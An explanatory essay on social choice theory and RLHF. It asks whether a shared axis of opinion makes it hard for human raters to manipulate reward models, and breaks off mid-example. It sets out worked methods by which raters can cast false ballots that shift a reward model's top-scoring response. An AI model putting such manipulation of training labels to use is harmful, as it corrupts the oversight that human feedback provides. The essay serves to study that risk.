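# Does a shared axis of opinion make it computationally hard for raters to manipulate a reward model?

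## What are single-peaked preferences, and what makes a vote hard to manipulate?

A reward model is a program that gives numerical scores to a language model's responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the reward model on the judgments of human raters, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This gives raters some influence over how the finished model behaves, and a rater who cares about that behaviour may get more of what they want by reporting insincere judgments.

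Voters face the same temptation in elections, and voting theorists have studied it for decades. Some of their work concerns computation. A dishonest vote only helps if the voter can work out which dishonest vote to cast, and under some voting rules that calculation is very hard. Other work concerns electorates whose members all see the options as lying along one line, such as left to right in politics. Together, they raise the question of whether a shared line makes the calculation harder or easier. How hard it is to find a lie that would help the voter is a separate question from whether one exists, and under some rules none does.

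### How comparisons become a vote

Raters mostly supply comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Where a rater ranks a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs. Training then searches for scores that predict the picks. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers response y to response y′ with probability

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

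and r is the score. Two responses with equal scores should each win half of their comparisons with one another. A lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73 percent of them, and a lead of three points to about 95 percent. The training procedure adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded picks as closely as possible.

This works like measurement as long as raters agree and differ only through slips of attention. Often, though, they differ because they want different things. Suppose that 60 percent of raters prefer a frank answer to a medical question and 40 percent think it reckless. The reward model still gives the answer a single score, which has to represent both groups. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that reward modelling is then a form of preference aggregation, not only statistical estimation, and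 that it fixes a tradeoff between conflicting values while obscuring how it did so. Under idealised conditions, the scores put the responses in the same order as the Borda rule, a classic voting rule. With m responses, the Borda rule gives m−1 points to the first choice on each ballot, m−2 to the next and so on down to 0, and the response with the most points wins.

If training is a vote, raters can vote strategically. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues from this analogy that contributors who understand the aggregation rule can shape the outcome through the labels they give and the comparisons they choose to supply. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter from Stanford, warns that annotators may label strategically if they believe certain patterns lead to better outcomes for them.

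Voting theory usually works with complete rankings, so a rater's *ballot* will mean the ranking of responses the rater reports, which may differ from the rater's true preferences. A ballot over five responses gives the same information as ten pairwise comparisons.

### Preferences along one axis

The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948, in a paper on how committees reach decisions. He expected them to arise in practical problems such as setting the school-leaving age or another numerical quantity. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20 percent. We would expect the politician's enthusiasm to fall as the rate moves away from 20 percent in either direction, so it would be surprising if their second choice were 70 percent and their third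 40 percent.

An axis is a fixed order of the responses, and a rater's *peak* is their favourite response. A rater's ranking is single-peaked on the axis if, of any two responses on the same side of the peak, the rater prefers the one closer to the peak. The definition uses only the order of the responses, not distances between them, and it doesn't specify how a rater compares a response on the left of the peak with one on the right.

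Take a question about the safe dose of a strong painkiller and five possible responses, from cautious to permissive:

- a refuses to answer
- b refuses but suggests asking a pharmacist
- c gives general information with warnings
- d gives the dose with a short caution
- e gives the dose and nothing else

A rater whose favourite is c may rank them as c, d, b, a, e or as c, b, a, d, e. The rater cannot put e above d, because d lies between c and e.

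Two other tests give the same result. A ranking fails the first if, of some three responses in axis order, the rater likes the middle one least. It passes the second if the rater's top two, top three and top four responses each form an unbroken stretch of the axis.

The second test makes it easy to count the single-peaked rankings. Only a response at one end of the axis can come last, since otherwise the responses above it would leave a gap. That gives two options for last place, here a or e. Once that response is removed, the rest form a shorter axis, so there are again two options for the next-to-last place. With m responses, this choice is made m−1 times before only the top response is left, so the axis allows 2^(m−1) of the m! (m × (m−1) × … × 1) possible rankings. The restriction is mild for very short lists but becomes severe as they grow. It allows 4 of 6 rankings for three responses,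 16 of 120 for five, and 512 of 3,628,800 for ten.

Black's main result is that, when the number of raters n is odd, the median peak beats every other response in a majority comparison. The median peak is the peak of the middle rater when the raters are lined up by their peaks from left to right. If the other response is to the left of the median peak, the middle rater prefers the median peak, and so does every rater further right, because the other response is further from their peaks on the same side. Together these raters number (n+1)/2, which is a majority. The same argument with left and right exchanged covers responses on the other side. A response that beats every other response in this way is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century theorist who proposed choosing it.

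Without an axis, there may be no such response. If one rater ranks three responses x, y, z, another y, z, x and another z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, which forms a cycle. Single-peaked ballots rule out such cycles. With an even number of raters, the result is slightly weaker because there are two middle raters, and every response from the peak of one to the peak of the other at least ties with each rival.

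Vlek (2009) points out in *Duncan Black* that Black was concerned with finding the winner and assumed that voters were honest. The effects of dishonest voting became a separate subject.

### Why lying can pay under almost any rule

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example of a voter who gains by lying. Three voters choose among three options, the option with the most first places wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Voter 1 puts *a* first and voter 2 puts *b* first. Voter 3 likes *c* best, then *b*, then *a*. If voter 3 votes honestly, all three options tie and *a* wins, which is the option voter 3 likes least. If voter 3 claims to like *b* best, *b* wins.

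One might hope to repair this with a cleverer rule. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no repair is available in general, and Mark Satterthwaite published the same result independently in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers every rule that picks a single winner from three or more options and accepts every possible ranking as a ballot. At least one of the following holds for any such rule:

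1. One fixed voter always gets his or her favourite, whatever the others report.
2. Some option can never win, whatever the ballots.
3. In at least one situation, some voter gets a better outcome by misreporting.

Hardly anyone would accept a rule with either of the first two defects, so reasonable rules have the last. Voting theorists call a rule *strategyproof* if no voter can ever gain by misreporting, and the theorem leaves almost no such rules to choose from. Adding chance helps little. Conitzer and Walsh cite a later theorem of Gibbard's, which shows that every strategyproof rule with a random element is a lottery over rules that each either give at most one voter any influence or allow only two options to ever win.

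Conitzer and Walsh list several harms of strategic voting, including that an option with wide support may lose because everyone expects it to lose, and that well-informed voters gain power over the rest. They also note that after a strategic vote, nobody knows how popular the options really were. This last harm seems the most serious for a reward model, because its training data are supposed to record what raters think.

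The theorem assumes that voters may hold and report any ranking, which is not the case when preferences are single-peaked. If every ballot fits one axis, the rule that picks the median peak is strategyproof. But a shared axis prevents manipulation only in combination with a suitable rule. Under the Borda rule, a rater can still gain by lying even when everyone's preferences are single-peaked. If a developer uses such a rule, any protection against manipulation has to come from something other than the shared axis.

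### Computation as a protection

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed one such source. They accepted that a profitable lie will sometimes exist and asked how much work it takes to find. They wrote that a voting method should be "easy to use but hard to abuse", meaning that counting the ballots should be quick and computing a successful manipulation should be slow. They compared this with cryptography, where the intended reader can decipher a message easily and an eavesdropper cannot.

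They made the idea exact by posing a decision problem. Given the options, a particular option c, and the ballots of all the other voters, can the remaining voter cast a ballot that makes c win? A voter who can answer this for each option can find the best result they can achieve.

Computer scientists judge such a problem by how the time to solve it grows with the size of the input. A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which means the number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Trying every ballot takes longer than polynomial time. With 20 responses there are about 2.4 × 10^18 rankings, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need 77 years. If only single-peaked ballots count, 524,288 remain and the same computer finishes in less than a thousandth of a second. But the number of single-peaked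 ballots doubles with each added response, and at 60 responses the search takes 18 years. A large number of ballots doesn't prove that a problem is hard, because a faster algorithm may solve it without checking them all.

To argue that no shortcut exists, theorists use the class NP, which contains the problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. The manipulation problem is in NP whenever the voting rule is quick to compute, because the proof is a successful ballot, which can be checked by counting the votes. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. No such algorithm exists unless P equals NP. The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to show how to quickly rewrite each instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one.

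Bartholdi and colleagues found that a single manipulator can solve the problem in polynomial time under the Borda rule and several other familiar methods. They also found that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP, under a scoring rule that chess federations use to break ties.

NP-hardness is a worst-case notion. It means that no fast algorithm handles every instance correctly (again unless P equals NP), but a simple method may still solve nearly all the cases that come up in practice. Bartholdi and colleagues granted that effective rules of thumb might exist, and that a cryptographer would want a scheme to be dependably hard to break, which they could not prove for voting. They added that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has a matching limit, since it shows that manipulable situations exist but not how common they are. The comparison is fair, but it only shows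 that the two theorems are equally weak in this respect, which doesn't help someone who wants to protect an actual vote.

They also conceded that people's preferences might have a special structure that makes opportunities for manipulation easy to recognise. Single-peaked preferences are one such structure, and in 2007 Toby Walsh asked what happens to hardness results when the electorate is single-peaked. Brandt, Brill and colleagues (2015), in *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections*, explain why the results might not survive. A hardness proof typically rewrites a difficult puzzle as an election, and that election can need an intricate mixture of ballots. If no single-peaked electorate can contain that mixture, the proof no longer applies. The problem may then be easy, or it may still be hard for another reason, which would need a new proof.

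### One manipulator or many, and what they know

A lone manipulator chooses one ballot, while a coalition chooses one for each member. The members may do best by casting different ballots, for example to spread points over several weak rivals so that none overtakes the response they favour. The manipulation problem also depends on whether all ballots count equally.

Suppose that k manipulators each choose between two ballots. If their votes have equal weight, only the number choosing each ballot matters, so there are k+1 possible results. If their weights differ, it also matters who chooses which ballot, and there can be up to 2^k results. With 30 manipulators, there are 31 possible results in the first case and can be more than a billion in the second. To divide its weight evenly between the two ballots, a coalition with weights 7, 5, 4 and 2 must find that 7 + 2 equals 5 + 4. This is easy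 with four numbers, but the general problem of whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum, called Partition, is NP-complete. Many hardness proofs for weighted votes encode an instance of Partition as an election.

Unequal weights arise in data labelling without anyone planning them. The standard training procedure adds up errors over all comparisons in the dataset, so a rater who labels three times as many pairs as another has roughly three times the influence. A labelling firm that tells its staff how to answer would act as a coalition.

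The most studied problem for single-peaked voters is *weighted coalition manipulation*: deciding whether a coalition can make a chosen response win, given its members' weights and everyone else's ballots and weights. *The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) sets out the model that most later work shares. The model counts a tie for first place as success and makes three assumptions about the setting.

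The axis is given as part of the input, on the grounds that in a society that cares about one issue, the candidates' positions on that issue are public. If the axis were not given, a manipulator could still recover one from the ballots in polynomial time. But the same ballots may fit several axes (single-peaked ballots always fit at least two, since any axis can be reversed), and the choice of axis can affect what the manipulators may do.

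The manipulators also know every other ballot. Few real raters would, but Bartholdi and colleagues defend the assumption as a precaution, since anyone protecting a vote should plan for a well-informed attacker. The assumption makes hardness results more convincing, because a lie that is hard to compute with full knowledge is no easier to compute with less. It makes easiness results less convincing, because a rater who cannot see the other labels may still fail to find a lie that would be easy to compute with full knowledge.

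Finally, the manipulators' own ballots must fit the axis. Elkind and colleagues interpret this to mean that everyone knows the axis and every reported ranking has to respect it. This assumption is convenient for theory but awkward in practice. Conitzer and Walsh point out that nobody can force preferences to be single-peaked, and that a rule rejecting ballots that weren't single-peaked would make voters with unusual but sincere views misreport them. The assumption also constrains manipulators, because it can rule out their most damaging ballots.

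### An example with three raters

In a small example that combines these ideas, three raters rank the five responses to the painkiller question, and their true preferences are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d, e. Rater 1 ranks them d, c, b, a, e. Rater 2 ranks them d, c, e, b, a. Rater 3's true ranking is c, d, b, a, e, but this rater is considering a different ballot. The Borda points are as follows.

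| Ballot | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: d c b a e | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Rater 2: d c e b a | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Rater 3, honest: c d b a e | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total with the honest ballot** | 2 | 5 | 10 | **11** | 2 |
| Rater 3, false: c b a d e | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total with the false ballot** | 3 | 6 | **10** | 9 | 2 |

With honest ballots, d beats c by 11 points to 10. Rater 3 prefers c but already gives it the full four points, so rater 3 can help c only by taking points from d. If rater 3 moves d from second place to fourth, d loses two points and c wins by 10 to 9. This lie makes only two of the ten pairwise labels implied by rater 3's ranking false, those that put b and a ahead of d.

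The lie does not change the median peak, because rater 3 reports c as the peak on both the true and false ballots. The three peaks are c, d and d, so the median is d in both cases. Response d also beats c by two raters to one with either ballot, so the false ballot makes the Borda rule choose a response that loses to d in a majority comparison.

Finding the ballot takes little effort. On this axis d can never come last, since only a and e can. So d gets at least one point from rater 3 and at least 9 in total, and c needs all four of rater 3's points to pass it. That leaves the single-peaked ballots with c on top, of which there are six:

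- c b a d e makes c the winner.
- c b d a e and c b d e a leave c and d tied at 10, which counts as success in the standard model.
- c d b a e, c d b e a and c d e b a leave d in front by 11 to 10.

If rater 3 could submit any ranking, 24 ballots would put c first, and 12 of them would make it the sole winner, including those that put d last. Restricting ballots to the axis removes most of the successful lies in this example, along with most of the ballots a manipulator would have to search. The one lie that still makes c the sole winner fits the axis, so checking ballots against the axis would not expose it. A sincere rater who likes c best and prefers a refusal to a precise dose would submit the same ballot.

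## Which voting rule does reward-model training apply?

In the painkiller example, rater 3's false ballot makes c win under the Borda rule. A rater could use the same trick on a reward model only if training follows the Borda rule or something close to it. Under idealised conditions it does, but in practice how closely training follows the rule depends on which pairs the raters compare, what kind of function computes the scores, and whether the developer settles disagreements between raters before training.

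### The loss

Take one prompt with m responses, and suppose that N raters each compare every pair. Let w(y, z) be the number of raters who pick y over z, so that w(y, z) + w(z, y) = N. Fitting the Bradley–Terry scores r to these picks means minimising the loss

L(r) = − Σ w(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. Each pick adds the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, σ(r(y) − r(z)). A pick with a predicted probability of 95 percent adds 0.05, and one with a predicted probability of 5 percent adds 3.0, so the loss mostly comes from picks that the scores get badly wrong.

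The loss pools all the picks without tracking who made them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include a rater's identity and, if some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the instruction each rater was following. Siththaranjan et al. proved that training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores, whatever the hidden context is.

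### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

The proof looks at how the loss changes when one score changes.

1. Raise r(y) slightly and hold the other scores fixed. Each comparison that y won against z now lowers the loss, at the rate 1 − σ(r(y) − r(z)). Each one that y lost raises the loss, at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)). Over all N comparisons of y with z, the net rate is N·σ(r(y) − r(z)) − w(y, z).

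2. At the minimum of the loss, these rates add up to zero for every response y. Therefore

   Σ w(y, z) = N · Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)),

   where both sums run over the responses z other than y. The left side is the number of comparisons that y won. Since a ballot gives a response one Borda point for each response ranked below it, the left side is also y's Borda score, B(y). The right side is the number of wins that the fitted model predicts for y.

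3. Add N/2 to both sides. Because σ(0) = 1/2, this amounts to including a comparison of y with itself, and the equation becomes B(y) + N/2 = N·f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all m responses. The function f is the same for every response and it increases with t. A response with more Borda points than another must therefore have a higher score, and the reverse also holds.

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity in step 2 to Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's. The identity means that the fitted scores reproduce each response's total number of wins, although they may not match the results for individual pairs. A strategic rater can exploit this because a false label that makes d lose to a lowers d's total by one, just as a label that makes d lose to c would.

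The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum, but sometimes it has none. In the painkiller example with honest ballots, every rater prefers c and d to the other three responses, so training can always reduce the loss further by widening the gap between the two groups' scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to keep the scores finite. The penalty adds λ·r(y) to the right side of the equation in step 3. That side still increases with r(y), so the ranking still follows the Borda scores.

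They checked the result in a simulation where the responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone values a number x below 0.8 at x. From 0.8 upwards, half the population values x at 2x and the other half values it at 0. The average value keeps rising with x, but the share of comparisons that a response wins, which is its Borda score, falls from about 90 percent just below 0.8 to about 45 percent just above. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores and departed from the average values. Comparisons record which response a rater prefers but not how strongly, so the doubled value that half the population placed on the highest numbers had little effect on the learned scores.

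The same researchers trained reward models on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs of responses, one safe and one "jailbroken", meaning a harmful answer to a prompt designed to defeat the safety training. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the jailbroken response in 52.4 percent of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness labels in 3.7 percent, and the one trained on both in 25.1 percent. This confirms that training compromises between conflicting criteria, but many voting rules would also produce an intermediate result, so it isn't specific evidence for Borda.

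### Uneven sampling

Step 3 needs raters to compare all pairs equally often, because otherwise f differs from one response to another. A change in the sampling can then change the winner without any rater changing their mind. After rater 3's false ballot, c has 10 wins and d has 9. Suppose the developer collects three times as many labels for the pair c and d as for any other pair, and the raters split on it in the same proportion as before. Raters 1 and 2 prefer d to c, so d now has 13 wins to c's 12. This gives d the higher score, and the false ballot no longer works.

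In that example, c and d appear in the same number of comparisons, so their win totals still show which is ahead. Win totals are unreliable in general, because a response can collect more wins just by appearing in more comparisons.

Unevenness also comes from the responses, which developers usually sample from a language model that tends to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues therefore define a response's Borda score as the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn comparison response. Comparisons with an answer count for more if the model produces it often.

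Under the honest ballots, d beats c by 11 points to 10. Suppose we add two slightly clumsier paraphrases of c, and every rater places both directly below c. Then c gains six points because it beats both paraphrases on all three ballots, while d gains only four because Rater 3 prefers the paraphrases to d. Now c wins by 16 points to 15, although a majority still prefers d to every other response. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, which gives responses in crowded regions less weight in the loss. This remedy requires someone to choose a measure of how similar two responses are.

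### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

A developer can also settle disagreements before training by having several raters label each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the resulting scores follow a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority comparisons.

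The derivation is the same as before with N = 1. Each pair now contributes one label, so a response's number of wins is the number of rivals it beats by majority. A Condorcet winner beats all m − 1 rivals and no other response can, so it gets the highest score, which Borda does not guarantee.

The penalty matters more with majority labels. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins every comparison in the training data, and the unpenalised loss has no minimum because training can always improve the fit by raising the winner's score. When an odd number of raters share an axis, a Condorcet winner always exists, so this is the normal case. Developers limit the size of the scores by penalising large parameters or by stopping training early.

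Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent deployments first take a majority vote and treat the minority labels as noise, but Xiao and colleagues think it more typical that only one rater labels each pair, since a second label would double the cost. They point out that the Borda and Copeland rules coincide when each pair has a single label. If a response wins all its recorded comparisons, standard training gives it the top score, and they offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well even though the Borda rule can miss a Condorcet winner.

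A weakness of this explanation is that, with one label per pair, the response that wins all its recorded comparisons may not be the one a majority of raters would choose. If only rater 3 labelled the painkiller prompt, and did so honestly, c would win all four of its comparisons even though the other two raters prefer d. On a prompt like this, the rule is closer to letting whoever happens to receive the prompt decide. The reward model pools opinions only to the extent that it generalizes from other raters' labels on similar prompts.

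### The three raters under both methods

The table shows each method's result on the painkiller ballots. The scores minimise the Bradley–Terry loss plus half the sum of the squared scores (λ = 1), and are rounded to one decimal place.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All labels, honest ballot:** wins out of 12 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Score | −1.0 | −0.3 | 1.0 | **1.3** | −1.0 |
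| **All labels, false ballot:** wins out of 12 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Score | −0.7 | 0.0 | **1.0** | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| **Majority labels, either ballot:** wins out of 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Score | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | **1.0** | −1.0 |

When the developer trains on all the labels, the false ballot moves c above d, as it did in the Borda count. If the developer trains on majority labels instead, the false ballot has no effect. Raters 1 and 2 outvote rater 3 on both falsified labels, so the training data are identical to those from the honest ballot.

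Under majority labels, d wins whatever rater 3 reports, because the other two raters both rank d first. Majority labelling is still not strategyproof when raters may hold and report any ranking, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also covers the Copeland rule once ties are broken in some fixed way.

### When the reward model cannot give every response its own score

The results so far assume that training can set each response's score freely. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for all responses, so changing one score changes others. Theorists mostly study the linear case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and training sets the weights.

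*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple example of what this rules out. Suppose three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that feature. It cannot produce the other four rankings, including the two that put the middle response first.

This is a problem for raters who share an axis, since they often like a middle response best. Suppose we give the painkiller responses a to e positions 0 to 4 and fit a linear reward to the honest ballots, with position as the only feature. The best weight has the same sign as the sum, over all 30 comparisons, of the winner's position minus the loser's. That sum is +12, so the weight is positive and e, which gives only the dose, gets the highest score. But e ties for the fewest Borda points, and every rater prefers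 both c and d to it.

Using both a response's position x and its square x² as features avoids the problem. Suppose a rater's utility for the response is −(x − p)², where p is the position the rater likes most. This expands to 2px − x² − p², which is a weighted sum of x and x² plus a constant. A linear reward with both features can therefore peak anywhere on the axis.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that linear rewards can fail even when the features can express what each rater wants. They assume that each rater's ranking comes from some linear reward and that training uses complete rankings from everyone. For a broad class of convex losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss, there are still cases where every rater prefers one response to another and the fitted reward ranks them the other way round. The fitted reward can also contradict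 a majority ranking that some linear reward would have matched.

Their counterexample uses three responses and a near-copy of each. The following numbers give a version of it:

- The responses F, G and H have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0).
- F′ and G′ are copies of F and G with the first feature lower by 0.01.
- H′ is a copy of H at (−0.01, 0.02).
- Two raters weigh the features (1, 1), and a third weighs them (−1, 0).

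All three raters prefer H′ to H. The first two value H′ at −0.01 + 0.02 = 0.01 and H at 0, and the third also values H′ at 0.01. On the larger comparisons between F, G and H, the third rater disagrees completely with the other two. The compromise that best fits those comparisons puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, with weights of about 0.45 and 0.03. Under these weights H′ scores about −0.004, which is less than H. The unanimous preference loses because it concerns a tiny difference, and getting it right would worsen the fit on comparisons that affect the loss far more. (Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the published proof, which they say can be corrected.)

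In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain this in terms of a budget. When raters disagree about a comparison, a large score gap in either direction produces a high loss, which limits how large the weights can grow. Weight used to fit one comparison leaves less for the others, and comparisons between very different responses, or in directions that occur often in the data, have more influence on the result.

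Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Their polynomial counterexample needs more responses as the degree rises, from 4 for a linear reward to 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. Changing the data works better. If the differences between compared responses point evenly in all directions and have equal length, a linear reward satisfies unanimity under suitable assumptions, though it can still contradict the majority.

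These theorems prove that failures exist but do not show how common they are. The linear theory also assumes fixed features, whereas large reward models usually learn their features during training. The failures matter for manipulation mainly because they make the outcome harder to predict from the labels, so a rater who plans a lie by counting Borda points may be wrong about its effect on the scores.

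### Rules and losses designed to behave differently

Training on majority labels only partly solves the problem for linear rewards. Ge and colleagues showed that it recovers the majority ranking whenever some linear reward can produce that ranking. But they proved that no linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can always respect unanimity. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it chooses the response with the best Copeland score among those that a linear reward could place there without violating a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both requirements and runs in polynomial time, but it is quite unlike ordinary training.

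Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a correction to each response's linear score and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy both requirements. They also penalise the linear part for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong, because new responses have no correction and a developer can score them only with the linear part. On a dataset of human judgments from a study of machine-assisted deliberation, their linear reward had 16 percent fewer violations than one fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss.

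*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) keeps ordinary training but replaces the loss. One of its losses approximates the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the raters' pairwise judgments. If Δ is the score of the response the rater picked minus the score of the other, the loss on each label is σ(−Δ/τ), where τ is a small positive number. This is close to 0 when the scores clearly agree with the label and close to 1 when they clearly contradict it, so the total is roughly the number of contradicted labels. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, the loss on a contradicted label keeps growing with the gap between the scores. An and colleagues proved that as τ shrinks to zero, the best-fitting scores approach a Kemeny ranking, or the nearest to one that the reward model can express. The drawback is that the new loss is almost flat when the scores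 strongly contradict a label, so training does little to correct them.

Their other new loss is meant to imitate the Copeland rule, but the case for it is weaker. They prove that, for a single pair, minimising the loss gives the majority's choice the higher score. But they note that the Bradley–Terry loss does the same, and it leads to Borda once there are many pairs. They also prove that, for given scores, a quantity computed from those scores approaches a count of wins minus losses. Neither result shows that minimising the loss over many pairs ranks responses by Copeland score. In its sharpest form, the main term of this loss also counts contradicted labels, as the Kemeny rule does.

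In simulations with five to nine alternatives, the Copeland-style loss usually found the Copeland winner when majorities were clear, while the Bradley–Terry loss often missed it when there were cycles or near-ties. The simulations gave every alternative its own free score and involved no language model, so they don't show how either loss would perform on real reward models.

### Where the comparison with an election strains

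Unlike a voter, who sees all the candidates, a rater sees only a few pairs and may never see the ones they would have to mislabel to benefit from lying. Rater 3 needs d to lose two extra comparisons to make c the sole winner, so a rater who receives only one comparison between d and a weak rival can at best produce a tie. But separate labels give a dishonest rater more freedom than a ballot does. Ten pairs can be labelled in 1,024 ways, and the labels need not form a ranking, let alone a single-peaked one. Rater 3 could label a, b and e all better than d while still labelling c best, which no single-peaked ballot allows.

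An election also decides only among the candidates on the ballot. Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model must score prompts and responses that no rater has seen, and that developers hope it reflects people who never labelled anything. A false label about painkillers might change the scores of answers about sleeping pills. This extends a rater's influence but makes the effects of a lie much harder to predict than in an election, where a voter can count points.

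The outcome is a set of scores rather than a single winner. In the standard idealised account of the next training stage, the language model's new probability of giving a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose c and d start equally likely and β is 10. The scores from the honest ballot make d about 18 times as likely as c, while those from the false ballot make c about 13 times as likely as d. A small change in scores can thus have a large effect on behaviour, and a rater can benefit from a lie even if it leaves the ranking unchanged. But since the model samples its answers, raters influence a lottery over responses, and under some conditions this can remove the incentive to lie.

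Finally, elections normally give each person one vote, whereas raters who supply more labels have more influence. If rater 3's labels count three times, c beats d by 18 points to 17 when everyone votes honestly, so rater 3 has no need to lie. Majority labelling limits this influence if each rater labels a pair only once, because labelling other pairs doesn't give a rater more votes on that pair. It doesn't help when only one rater labels a pair, because that rater's choice is then the majority.

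## How hard is manipulation when preferences can take any form?

Training a reward model on every label roughly follows the Borda rule, and training it on majority labels follows the Copeland rule. Without a shared axis, how hard these rules are to manipulate depends mostly on how many raters are lying. Under both rules, a lone rater who knows the other ballots can quickly find the best lie available. Under the Borda rule, the problem becomes NP-hard for two raters who cooperate.

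### A lone rater

Bartholdi and colleagues gave a greedy method that builds the false ballot from the top down. Suppose a rater wants response c to win.

1. Put c first.
2. For the next place, look for a response that could take it without finishing ahead of c. If several could, pick any of them.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If no remaining response fits some place, c cannot win.

In the painkiller example, the ballots of raters 1 and 2 give a 1 point, b 3, c 6, d 8 and e 2. If rater 3 puts c first, c gets 10 points in total. Putting d second would add 3 points and bring it to 11, but a, b or e can safely go second. One ballot the method can produce is c, a, e, b, d, with which c beats d by 10 points to 8. Rater 3 cannot make a, b or e win, because even in first place they would reach only 5, 7 and 6 points, and d already has 8.

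The method finds a successful ballot whenever one exists. Suppose it gets stuck at a place worth s points. Then s+1 responses remain for the places worth s, s−1 and so on down to 0, and each of them would pass c if it received s points. Any ballot has only s places worth less than s points, so at least one of these responses must get s points or more and pass c.

With m responses, there are at most m places to fill and at most m responses to test for each place, so 60 responses require at most 3,600 tests per target.

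If the ballot has to fit an axis, the method only needs to limit the candidates for the next place to the nearest unplaced response on either side of c. Moving one of these up to a place where it doesn't overtake c only pushes other responses down, so the rater can still pick either one that doesn't overtake c. In the example, second place must go to b or d, and d would overtake c. Putting b second and a third leads to c, b, a, d, e, which is the false ballot rater 3 cast before. A lone rater therefore faces no computational barrier under the Borda rule, with or without an axis.

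Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the greedy method works for any rule that gives each response a score, elects the highest, and never lowers a response's score when a rater ranks it above more rivals. These rules include Copeland, plurality (most first places wins) and maximin, which scores each response by its support in its worst pairwise comparison. So if a lie works under majority labels, a lone rater can find it as easily as under the Borda rule.

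### Two raters

Two cooperating raters could each apply the greedy method in turn, but this can fail. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with four responses, here called p, x, y and z. There are two honest raters. One submits the ranking z, x, y, p, and the other submits y, z, x, p. Two manipulators want p to win.

| Ballots counted | p | x | y | z |
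|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two honest ballots | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Honest ballots, plus p x y z twice | 6 | **7** | 6 | 5 |
| Honest ballots, plus p y x z and p x z y | **6** | **6** | **6** | **6** |

The ballot p, x, y, z fails for the first manipulator, even though it looks best because it gives the most points to the weakest rival. It brings all three rivals to 5 points, so the second manipulator must give one of them 2 more, and that rival then beats p. The pair of ballots in the last row produces a four-way tie, which counts as success in the standard model.

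Since p finishes on 6 points, x can take at most 3 more, y 2 and z 1. These allowances, called *gaps*, add up to 6. Each of the two manipulators must give the rivals 2, 1 and 0 points, so together they also hand out 6, and every rival has to receive exactly its gap.

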